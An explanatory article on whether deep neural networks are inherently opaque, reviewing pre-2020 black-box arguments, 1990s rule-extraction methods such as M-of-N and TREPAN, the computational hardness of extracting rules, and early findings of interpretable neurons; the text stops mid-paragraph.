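# Pre-2020 claims that deep neural networks are inherently opaque, tested against later research

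## What it meant to call a deep network a black box

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusted during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and, as large language models, write essays and code. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but reading the numbers does not reveal why the network gave a particular answer. For this reason, many statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers called deep networks black boxes in the two decades before 2020. Some thought the opacity was inherent to the technique, and some concluded that courts and hospitals should use simpler models. Their arguments differed, so evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others.

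### How a network computes

The basic element of a deep network is the neuron, or unit. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function, very often one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves others unchanged. The output is called the neuron's activation. With that function, inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1 give a total of 4 and an activation of 4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the total is −2 and the activation is 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs, and "deep" means that several layers lie between the input and the answer. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer.

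The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would make that error larger or smaller. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many examples. No one chooses what each neuron responds to. If a neuron ends up responding to curved edges or to the names of cities, it does so because that lowered the error.

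A large language model is a network of this kind that works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which the calculation at one position in the text can use activations from earlier positions. Language models add to the problem of opacity mainly through their size and breadth. They have billions of weights, and they use the same set of weights for translation, arithmetic and legal advice. A model with one billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications per token, which would take a person almost 32 years at one per second.

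### Two kinds of black box, and what people do about them

The term "black box" covers two largely unrelated situations. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separated functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Her main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner could end the secrecy by publishing the formula, whereas a deep network would still be too complicated to follow if its weights were published. The arguments about deep networks are about complexity, and "black box" without qualification means a model too complicated to follow.

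One response is to avoid building such a model. An inherently interpretable model has a form that its designers restrict during training so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote the idea down as an optimisation problem:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

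Here f is a candidate model, the zᵢ are the n training examples, and Loss measures the error on each. Ordinary training minimizes only the loss, without the penalty or the constraint. The penalty might count the rules in a rule list, and the constant C sets how much extra error the designer will accept to remove one rule. A constraint is a hard requirement, for example that predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises. What counts as interpretable depends on the field. A short list of variables helps a judge, but restricting a photograph classifier to a few pixels would not help anyone.

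Another response is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The method may fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, or draw a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image where a small change would most alter the output. Rudin used "explanation" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. Much of the later disagreement with her depends on that choice of word.

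Mechanistic interpretability also begins with a finished network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The paper classes it as post-hoc, which is right about the timing, but the standard of success is different. A stand-in model can match a network's outputs while using variables that the network ignores, whereas a mechanistic account has to identify parts of the network and correctly describe what they do.

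A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Researchers often describe it as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and a circuit as a subgraph.

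Researchers can study these parts by observation or by intervention. Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron detects curves. To observe it, she can show the network thousands of images and note which ones produce high activations, which yields a correlation. To intervene, she can set the neuron's activation to zero (ablation) or replace it with the value from a run on another image (patching), then check whether the network still tells circles from squares. Intervening tests whether the neuron does what she thinks it does.

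### What the critics wrote

Few of the writers whom people cite for the opacity of deep networks said that understanding them was impossible in principle. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, was defending black boxes. He told fellow statisticians that they relied too much on simple equations, and that in prediction accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which let many trees vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since working out how 100 trees reached a majority was "a Herculean task". Neural networks were among the methods he called "complex black boxes". His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", which makes little sense if the second step cannot be done. (Breiman also wrote of a black box that is "at least, partly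 unknowable", but the box in that sentence is nature, which produces the data. He did not say it of the model.)

Breiman illustrated this with records of 155 hepatitis patients, on which a random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, the standard readable method. He then shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much worse the forest's predictions became. Two variables stood out, and either of them alone carried nearly all the predictive power. In the regression, two other variables had stood out. Breiman had learned something about hepatitis from a model nobody could read, without learning how the forest itself worked. Rudin later made explicit the distinction between explaining how the world works and explaining how a model works.

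DARPA, the American military's research agency, took a similar position for different reasons. Its call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and the least explainable. Programme manager David Gunning's document for bidders, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described machine learning models as "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand". Its chart of accuracy against explainability was not based on data, and the explainability axis was labelled "notional". DARPA was offering money for research to ease the tension, so "inherent" here meant something like hard to reduce. One strategy it suggested was "deep explanation", changing how engineers train deep networks so that the networks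 learn more explainable features.

Also in 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by corporate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by how machine learning works at scale. Only the third kind concerns the inside of a network.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton doubted that the usual claim had a clear meaning. He split transparency into three properties. Simulatability means that a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time, given the input and the parameters. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, while the procedures for deep networks worked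 well without anyone knowing why.

Simple models do not automatically have these properties. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and Lipton thought that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep decision tree. Readable weights can also mislead. For example, whether vaccination raises or lowers a model's estimate of flu risk may depend on whether age is among the other inputs. Lipton conceded a clear advantage to linear models only on algorithmic transparency, and he limited even that to what researchers could guarantee "at present". He also noted that people have none of the three properties.

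Later writers kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats every simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because a network small enough to work through by hand may still come from a training procedure with no guarantees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Any network with published weights arguably meets that definition, even if nobody can follow its computation.

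Rudin made the strongest statements. She wrote that deep learning models "tend to be" black boxes "too complicated for any human to comprehend", "because they are highly recursive". This claim concerns the limits of human understanding rather than the tools of 2018, though "tend to be" allows exceptions. Her claim about post-hoc explanations was categorical: "Explanations must be wrong." She was more careful about whether some high-stakes decision might need a complete black box, and wrote that she had not yet encountered one.

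### Six claims at three strengths

At least six separate claims run through this literature.

1. Single neurons carry no stable meaning. This denies decomposability at the level where one would first look for it.
2. Nobody can extract a short and accurate description from a trained network. Breiman's remark about the 100 trees is a claim of this type about forests.
3. Explanations of a black box cannot be faithful, meaning that they cannot describe what the model actually computes. This is Rudin's argument.
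4. High-stakes uses lose nothing by switching to inherently interpretable models. Rudin held this cautiously in 2018. By 2021 she and her colleagues wrote that there was "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff", and that interpretable networks suffice even for images.
5. Equally good models differ inside, so any one mechanism is arbitrary. The premise goes back to Breiman, who found that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.
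6. People cannot survey the computation. This is the denial of simulatability, and philosophers have made the most of it.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Every neuron in a network could be unreadable on its own, yet the network could still have a short description in terms of directions across many neurons. Or every neuron could have a plain meaning, but there could be too many neurons for anyone to take in. Even if the first three claims were all false, a hospital might still do just as well with a scoring sheet as with a deep network.

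Each claim also comes in different strengths, and authors slide between them, sometimes within a paragraph.

| Claim | True of the methods then available | True of any method | True in principle for human minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neurons | Existing tools found no stable meaning in most neurons | No tool will, because the neurons have none | People lack concepts for what neurons respond to |
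| 2. Description | Extracted descriptions were too long or too inaccurate | Every accurate description is nearly as long as the network | Every accurate description is too long for a person |
| 3. Faithfulness | Existing explanations misdescribed the model | Anything simpler than the model misdescribes it somewhere | Anything simple enough for a person omits something that matters |
| 4. No loss | Interpretable models did as well on the tasks people had tried | Every high-stakes task has an interpretable model that does as well | No high-stakes task needs a computation beyond human grasp |
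| 5. Arbitrariness | Comparisons had found different mechanisms | No comparison will find a shared one | Any shared mechanism is beyond what people can recognise |
| 6. Survey | Nobody could follow the steps with the aids of the day | No aid will make the steps followable | Human memory and lifespans are too short for the steps |

The first column is about a particular moment in history. A result already in print at that moment could refute it, as could an old technique that turns out to work when someone applies it properly to the networks of its time, but a technique from 2024 could not.

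In most rows, one good counterexample refutes the claim in the second column. The counterexample must be an account of a network that holds on inputs the researchers did not use to find it, and interventions on the parts it names should change the output as it predicts. A complete account of a network with a few hundred neurons refutes the claim about all networks, but not the claim about large language models. Repeated failures to find a counterexample make a claim more plausible, but only a mathematical argument could establish it. Rudin offered one for faithfulness, roughly that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model. A critic has to challenge its premises, especially the premise that an explanation must reproduce everything.

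The fourth claim reverses the burden of proof because it asserts that something exists. If the best interpretable model to date does worse than a black box on some task, that is evidence against the version about methods then available. But a better interpretable model could still exist, so the version about any method is hard to refute by experiment, which is a reason to be a little wary of it.

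The last column concerns people, so better software does not automatically change it. The relevant evidence would be a person who can use some account of the network to predict correctly what it will do in new cases and what will happen when someone alters a part. Whether that is enough depends on what it means to survey a computation. If it means going through every step, a person cannot survey a billion-weight model, because each token would take 32 years. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thought the vagueness could span only several orders of magnitude. If it means knowing only the steps that matter for the answer, whether a person can do it depends on how many of those steps there are, which researchers have to find out by looking inside networks.

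## Extracting rules from trained networks in the 1990s

Researchers were looking for those steps more than a decade before Breiman called neural networks black boxes. Much of the early work grew out of expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules, because getting those rules from human specialists was slow and awkward. A network could learn from examples instead, but it stored what it learned as weights. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared a trained network to Fermat's note about his last theorem, in which he claimed a wonderful discovery but did not include it. They and many others worked on rule extraction, the translation of a trained network into if-then rules that a person can read.

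Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to the expert systems that Gallant built from neural networks in the late 1980s. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes how one of these systems, which made medical diagnoses, justified a conclusion. The program listed the inputs that had pushed a unit towards its current value, then selected them in order of weight, largest first, until their combined weight exceeded that of all the other inputs. The selected inputs became the conditions of a rule that the other inputs could not overturn. Doctors found the rules reasonable, but many of the rules that could be extracted this way were irrelevant.

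A rule of this kind must hold for the network whatever the values of the inputs it leaves out. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, Craven and Shavlik give the example of a unit with five yes-or-no inputs, weighted 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, that fires when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 9. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the total is at least 10 whatever the values of inputs 3 and 4, so "if 1 and 2 and not 5, then fire" is a valid rule. Without the condition on input 5, the total could drop to 6 and the rule would be false. This rule and two others, each with three conditions, fully describe when the unit fires.

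By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need classifying, and *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) supplied the scheme that later writers used. Decompositional methods extract rules for each unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods ignore the units and look for rules that connect inputs directly to outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two. DEDEC, an eclectic method summarised in Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, uses the weights to rank the inputs by importance, then learns rules from cases using only the important inputs.

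The survey also set four standards for the extracted rules. Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules classify correctly, and fidelity is the share on which they agree with the network. Consistency means that rules from different training runs classify new cases in the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each, which is easy but only indirectly indicates whether people understand them.

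### Reading rules off the weights

The most direct decompositional approach searches combinations of a unit's inputs and keeps each minimal combination that guarantees the unit will fire. Towell and Shavlik called their version SUBSET. A unit with five inputs of weight 2 and a threshold of 5 fires when any three inputs are active, because two give only 4 and three give 6. There are 10 ways to choose three inputs from five, so SUBSET needs 10 rules. A unit with 20 equal inputs that fires when any 10 are active needs 184,756 rules.

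Finding the rules also takes a lot of computation. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ possible sets of conditions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether turning that input on or off could help the unit fire. This reduces the count to 2ⁿ, or about a million for 20 inputs, but it still doubles with every extra input. Researchers therefore limited the number of conditions in a rule. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four and, as Towell and Shavlik report, still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units.

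Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists of rules often had a simple pattern. The 10 rules for the five-input unit together mean "3 of these 5", and the 184,756 rules together mean "10 of these 20". Their own method, M-of-N, looks for rules in that form directly.

The algorithm first sorts a unit's inputs into groups with similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other, and gives every input in a group the group's average weight. In the worked example, a unit ends up with four inputs of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, short of the threshold, while two strong inputs reach 12.2. The weak inputs can never make a difference, so the algorithm deletes them. It also switches off each remaining group in turn while running the training examples, and deletes any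 group that isn't needed for any example. Since these changes may affect when a unit fires, the algorithm retrains the thresholds with the weights held fixed. It then writes out the rule, in this case "if 2 of these 3 inputs are on, fire". When several groups with different weights survive, it tries to break the weighted sum into a few M-of-N rules, but keeps the sum if that would take more than five.

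The main test was recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where a protein binds to start reading a gene. The researchers had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and a set of rules from the biological literature that was so strict it recognised none of the promoters. They built a network whose units and connections copied those rules, trained it on the examples, and extracted nine new rules from its roughly 3,000 connections. They called the new rules "somewhat murky". On unseen sequences, these rules were about as accurate as the network, while the 322 rules produced by SUBSET were less accurate. On a second DNA problem, finding the boundaries where cells cut out surplus material, the M-of-N rules did slightly better than the network, probably because discarding weak connections removed some accidental patterns learned from the training data.

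The work also produced a small biological result. The starting rules included conditions on the twist of the DNA helix, but after training the network no longer used them, which suggested that letters outside the two main binding sites matter less than the theory implied.

On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 93% of the time for the boundaries and 99% for the promoters. (The 99% does not quite fit with the rest of the published table, where agreement is 98% even on the examples that the network got right.) But the rules were of little use for predicting the network's errors. When the network misclassified an example, they repeated the mistake only 31% of the time in the boundary problem and 10% in the promoter problem.

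M-of-N also had an advantage because the units already had names from the biologists' rules, such as "minus 10 region", and the method assumed that training would not change what they represented. Towell and Shavlik listed the need for a network that was comprehensible before training as a limitation. Craven and Shavlik explained that in an ordinary network, a meaningful property is often spread over many hidden units (those between input and output), and a single unit may represent several properties. A rule about such a unit can be correct but uninformative.

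Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, did not use the biologists' rules. They compared a unit's weights with templates, each an idealised set of weights for one M-of-N rule. The template for "2 of A, B and C" gives those inputs equal weight and all others zero. The program scales each template to fit the real weights as closely as possible, then chooses the nearest. A unit with 10 inputs could match any of 393,660 rules, and one with 20 inputs more than 46 billion. With inputs coded as −1 and +1, they proved that 30 and 110 templates, respectively, were enough. In the promoter problem the method gave a single rule, which requires at least 5 of 13 particular letters to be in place. The rule was right 87.6% of the time, against 94.2% for the network. In predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, the rules scored 95.9% and the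 network 95.7%.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It treats the network as an oracle that can classify any input, and learns a decision tree from those classifications without using the network's weights.

An ordinary tree-learning program splits the training examples into smaller and smaller groups, so the lower branches depend on very few cases. TREPAN can generate more cases and use the network to label them. The generated inputs satisfy all the conditions above the current branching point, and their values are drawn in the proportions found in the training data. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. It starts with the best single-variable test, then tries to improve it by adding conditions to make an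 M-of-N test. A branch ends when almost all the cases reaching it belong to one class.

TREPAN also chooses where to grow next. For each unfinished branch n it calculates

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch that receives 40% of inputs with 90% agreement scores 0.04. One that receives 10% with 50% agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. The user can stop at any size, and in the published tests the limit was 15 branching points.

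Craven and Shavlik tried it on four problems and compared it with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees directly from data. All scores are for cases left out of training.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Branching points, TREPAN and C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 and 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 and 11.2 |
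| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 and 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 and 20.1 |

The protein-coding result is the most striking, because a tree with 10 branching points outperformed one with 155. This is decent evidence that a network can contain a compact and fairly accurate description that a direct search of the data misses. The promoter tree is a weaker account of the network, since the two disagreed on one sequence in seven. In later tests, Craven and Shavlik allowed larger trees. On protein-coding DNA, the number of conditions roughly doubled, from 36 to 70.5, and accuracy rose to 93.1%. On promoters, the number of conditions rose from about 24 to more than 105, but accuracy did not improve.

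TREPAN works on any classifier, which its inventors rightly counted as an advantage. But two networks with the same outputs would give the same tree, apart from chance differences in sampling, even if their internal workings were completely different. The tree is therefore a stand-in for the network rather than an account of its mechanism, and researchers could not check it by altering a part of the network.

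Zhou found that the whole field confused two aims, accuracy and fidelity to the network. When the network gets a case wrong, rules that agree with it lose accuracy, and rules that give the right answer lose fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity can therefore be no more accurate than the network. Zhou advised researchers to decide what the rules are for. Those who want a readable and accurate classifier should ignore fidelity, because the network is only a tool for finding good rules. For those who want to understand the network, rules that improve on it are defective. By that standard, much of the success that Towell and Shavlik reported was in finding good rules rather than in explaining the network.

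### What was hard about larger networks

Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction* that after nearly a decade of active research the technique had not made the impact it should have. They thought it still could if researchers attended to issues they had overlooked. Three years earlier, they had claimed that TREPAN "scales well to large networks", but their test networks were small by later standards, with a single layer of at most 40 hidden units, and no problem had more than 64 input variables.

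Image classifiers break several of the assumptions behind these methods. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels allows 3⁷⁸⁴ sets of conditions, a number with 375 digits. Even if a program searched only a small part of that space, a rule such as "if pixel 412 is dark and pixel 97 is light" would mean nothing to a reader. SUBSET and M-of-N both assume that a unit is fully on or fully off, but the units in most modern networks can output any positive number. TREPAN originally invented inputs by drawing each variable separately, which would produce visual noise instead of pictures, and a tree that matches a network on noise may not match it on photographs.

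According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also provide a fast way to solve a huge family of other problems. Computer scientists have searched for one for decades without success.

Satisfiability, one problem in that family, shows why exact extraction is hard. The problem is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", can be made true or false so that every clause holds. A single unit can compute that clause if A and C have weight 1, B has weight −1, and the unit fires when its total exceeds −0.5. It then fails to fire only when A and C are off and B is on. A network with one such unit for each clause, and an output unit that fires only if all of them do, outputs 1 exactly when every clause holds. A program that could quickly turn any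 network into exact rules for the output 1 would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, because it would find no rules if the clauses contradict each other and at least one rule if they do not.

Checking existing rules is no easier in general. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm examines how hard it is to tell whether a set of rules applies to a network, whether the rules contradict each other, and whether they cover every input. For the network of clauses, the rule "the output is always 0" applies only if the clauses cannot all hold, so checking it means solving the same problem. Methods that check rules quickly have to err towards rejecting them. Thrun's method calculates the range of values each unit could take under a rule and accepts the rule only if those ranges guarantee the output. It never accepts a false rule, but because it treats the units in a layer as independent,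 it can reject true ones, and the rules it finds tend to be too specific.

### From hard extraction to opacity

The hardness results rule out a method that extracts exact rules from every possible network with a reasonable amount of computation, but they do not show that a network must be opaque if nobody can extract its rules. They leave open whether a particular network has a readable description, and how hard it is to find a description that is right 95% of the time. A network built to encode a difficult logic puzzle probably has little in common with one that learned to recognise promoters. Golea's result also covers learning rules directly from data, without a network, and difficulty in learning a rule list is little reason to call the list opaque.

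A description can also be short but hard to find. Two 300-digit prime numbers are a short description of their product, but nobody knows how to recover them from it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. So the claim that a network has no short, accurate description needs evidence beyond the difficulty of finding one.

The 184,756 rules show only that "if A and B and C" is a poor language for describing a unit that counts. A language that includes counting can describe the same unit in one line. But changing the language does not always help. If a unit has 20 inputs with 20 very different weights, and all of them matter, an "M of N" description will be no shorter than the list of weights. Towell and Shavlik conceded that only copying a unit and its connections could rule out every kind of discrepancy between rules and network. What a shorter description leaves out may be important,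 and the only way to find out is to examine the particular network.

The claim of inherent opacity was already false for some networks in the 1990s. The MONKS problems, a standard set of test problems, have only 432 possible inputs. In one of them, the task is to tell whether exactly two of six attributes have a certain value, which takes 15 ordinary if-then rules with six conditions each to express. Alexander and Mozer trained a network with two hidden units on 169 of the cases and extracted rules from its weights. One hidden unit detected "at least two", the other detected "at least three", and the output unit combined them into "at least two but not three". The rules classified all 432 cases correctly. They gave a short, exact description of the whole trained network based on its parts, though Alexander and Mozer did not test whether altering those parts changed the output as the rules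 predict. The network was also very small, so this result does not refute the claim about large networks.

Most researchers who later studied large networks gave up on finding exact rules for everything a network does. Those who look for circuits in language models usually pick one behaviour, find the parts that produce it, and describe those parts in terms of learned features instead of raw inputs. Using features avoids the useless rules about pixels, and focusing on one behaviour makes the description much shorter, because most of the network contributes little to any one behaviour.

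Searching for circuits has the same worst-case problem. A network with only 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, about 10³⁰, so nobody can try them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable in the worst case, even for plain layered networks, though some more modest versions are not. The network of clauses gives an example. Suppose the proposed circuit is the output unit with nothing connected to it, which always outputs 0. Checking whether it matches the full network on every input requires solving satisfiability again. As with rules, a researcher can still find a good circuit by a shortcut and test it on thousands of inputs. But she will often be unable to prove that no smaller circuit would do, or that hers matches the network on the inputs she did not try.

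## Interpretable neurons found before 2020 and the dispute over what they showed

A rule or a circuit is readable only if its parts mean something. Towell and Shavlik started with units that biologists had already named. The units of an ordinary network have no names, and the idea of distributed representation gave people a reason to expect that no names would fit. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described this idea in 1986. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The opposite is local representation, with a separate unit for each thing. Neuroscientists call such a unit a grandmother cell, after an imaginary neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother.

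A local scheme, with one unit per animal, needs 16 units to tell 16 animals apart. A distributed scheme needs only four, because four units that are each on or off have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. If the patterns are arbitrary, each unit is on for eight unrelated animals and means little by itself. But the four units could also stand for "large", "furry", "aquatic" and "predatory", and each would then have a plain meaning even though no animal had its own unit. Distributed representation makes uninterpretable units likely but not inevitable, so researchers had to look inside trained networks to find out which kind of units they had.

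### Single units in language models

Some of the clearest examples came from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order, one piece at a time. Each unit has a memory cell, and the network updates the cell's value at every step:

new value = f × old value + i × candidate value

The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each step. The cell keeps its old value when f = 1 and i = 0, and takes on a new one when f = 0 and i = 1.

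Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They coloured each character by a cell's value and looked for patterns. One cell's value started high on every line and fell with each character until the line break, so it effectively measured line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments in the code, or inside the brackets after an "if". During training, the error signal reached back only 100 characters, but the quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230, so it had apparently learned a general rule from shorter quotations. The evidence was purely visual. It showed that the cell's value correlated with quotation marks, but did not establish that the network used the cell to close them.

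In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. They then fitted a simple classifier to the unit activations to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and found that most of the predictive signal came from a single unit. Classifying IMDB film reviews only by whether this "sentiment neuron" was above or below a threshold was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

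They also showed that the unit influences what the model writes. When they fixed its value at 1, the model wrote new reviews full of praise ("Best hammock ever!"). When they fixed it at −1, the model wrote complaints, although some contained a kind sentence or two.

Radford and colleagues inferred that the model kept almost all of its information about sentiment in this one unit, but their results don't quite establish that. The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other units add little to a classifier that already has the sentiment neuron, which would also be true if they held a second copy of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated the neuron and got equivocal effects on performance, according to Leavitt and Morcos (2020) in *Selectivity considered harmful*, so the model may not depend on the unit even though the unit can steer it.

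The most thorough study of single units in this period was *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), which examined subject-verb agreement. To continue "the boy near the cars" with "greets" rather than "greet", a model has to remember that the subject was singular and ignore the plural noun in between. Lakretz and colleagues took an existing model trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units, and ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn. They measured how often the model still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%.

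Ablating unit 776, the plural unit, reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet", but had little effect when the subject was singular. Ablating unit 988, the singular unit, reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets", but had little effect when the subject was plural. Ablating any other unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance on these harder sentences. Removing unit 776 or 988 made almost no difference in easy sentences, where the verb comes right after the subject. On sentences taken from real text, removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing the singular unit had no comparable effect there, which Lakretz and colleagues took as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences.

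They then worked out how the units do it. Each number unit takes on a value at the subject, holds it through the intervening words with its forget gate f close to 1 and its input gate i close to 0, and passes it on when the verb is due. Each unit's outgoing weights push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. A third unit, unit 1150, is largely responsible for setting the gates at the right time. Its value rises from the subject to the main verb, even when another verb comes in between, and drops immediately afterwards. Its connections to the gates of both number units are far stronger than almost any others those gates receive, and while its value is positive, they push f towards 1 and i towards 0.

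In this small circuit, single neurons have a stable meaning, and the interventions largely had the predicted effects. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated the key results in copies of the model trained from other random starting points, so the units were not a fluke of one training run.

The same model also used a distributed code for grammatical number. Without the two number units, a simple classifier could still predict the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words, until the second noun arrived and the activity switched to that noun's number. At least ten other units followed the most recent noun in this way. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than ablating random groups of ten units did. The terms "local" and "distributed" therefore both apply, even to one grammatical feature in one network. This account covers only 13 of the 1,300 units.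 Other units carried information about sentence structure, but their behaviour over the course of a sentence was not easy to interpret.

### Matching neurons to visual concepts

Researchers could label neurons in image networks in bulk. Most image networks of the time were convolutional, so each unit applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This produced a map of numbers that were high wherever the pattern the unit responded to appeared. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these maps with images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to almost 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.

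For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data set, and marked the regions above that level. They then scored the match with each concept by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both the unit's regions and the concept ÷ pixels in either

If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both, the union is 2,000 pixels and the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04.

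That threshold is low. If the unit's regions and the lamps were equal in size, an 8% overlap would meet it. But a high threshold would be unfair, because a unit marks only its top 0.5% of positions. Even a flawless detector of something that fills 5% of the pixels could score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues reported that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

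Human raters also checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, raters accepted human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. For those 194 units, a second group of raters found that the human descriptions fit in 91% of cases and the automatic labels in 71%. The automatic method therefore gave a good label to roughly 138 units, just over half the layer. It did much worse in the first layer, partly because its list of concepts had few words for simple edges and shapes. Only 57 of the 96 units in that layer passed the first test, and raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels for those.

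These networks developed detectors for lamps and wheels during training, although no one had designed them to do so. In one network, the detectors appeared after about 10,000 updates. The detectors also depended on the task. Networks trained to recognise places developed more kinds of detector than networks trained to recognise objects, presumably because recognising a bed helps to identify a bedroom. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour detectors, since its inputs contained no colour.

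### Whether neurons are special directions

*Network Dissection* was partly a response to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which had cast doubt on interpreting individual neurons. People usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, which are weighted sums of all the neurons in a layer with the weights chosen at random. If φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, the method for a neuron finds the images with the largest φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For a random direction, they replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers v.

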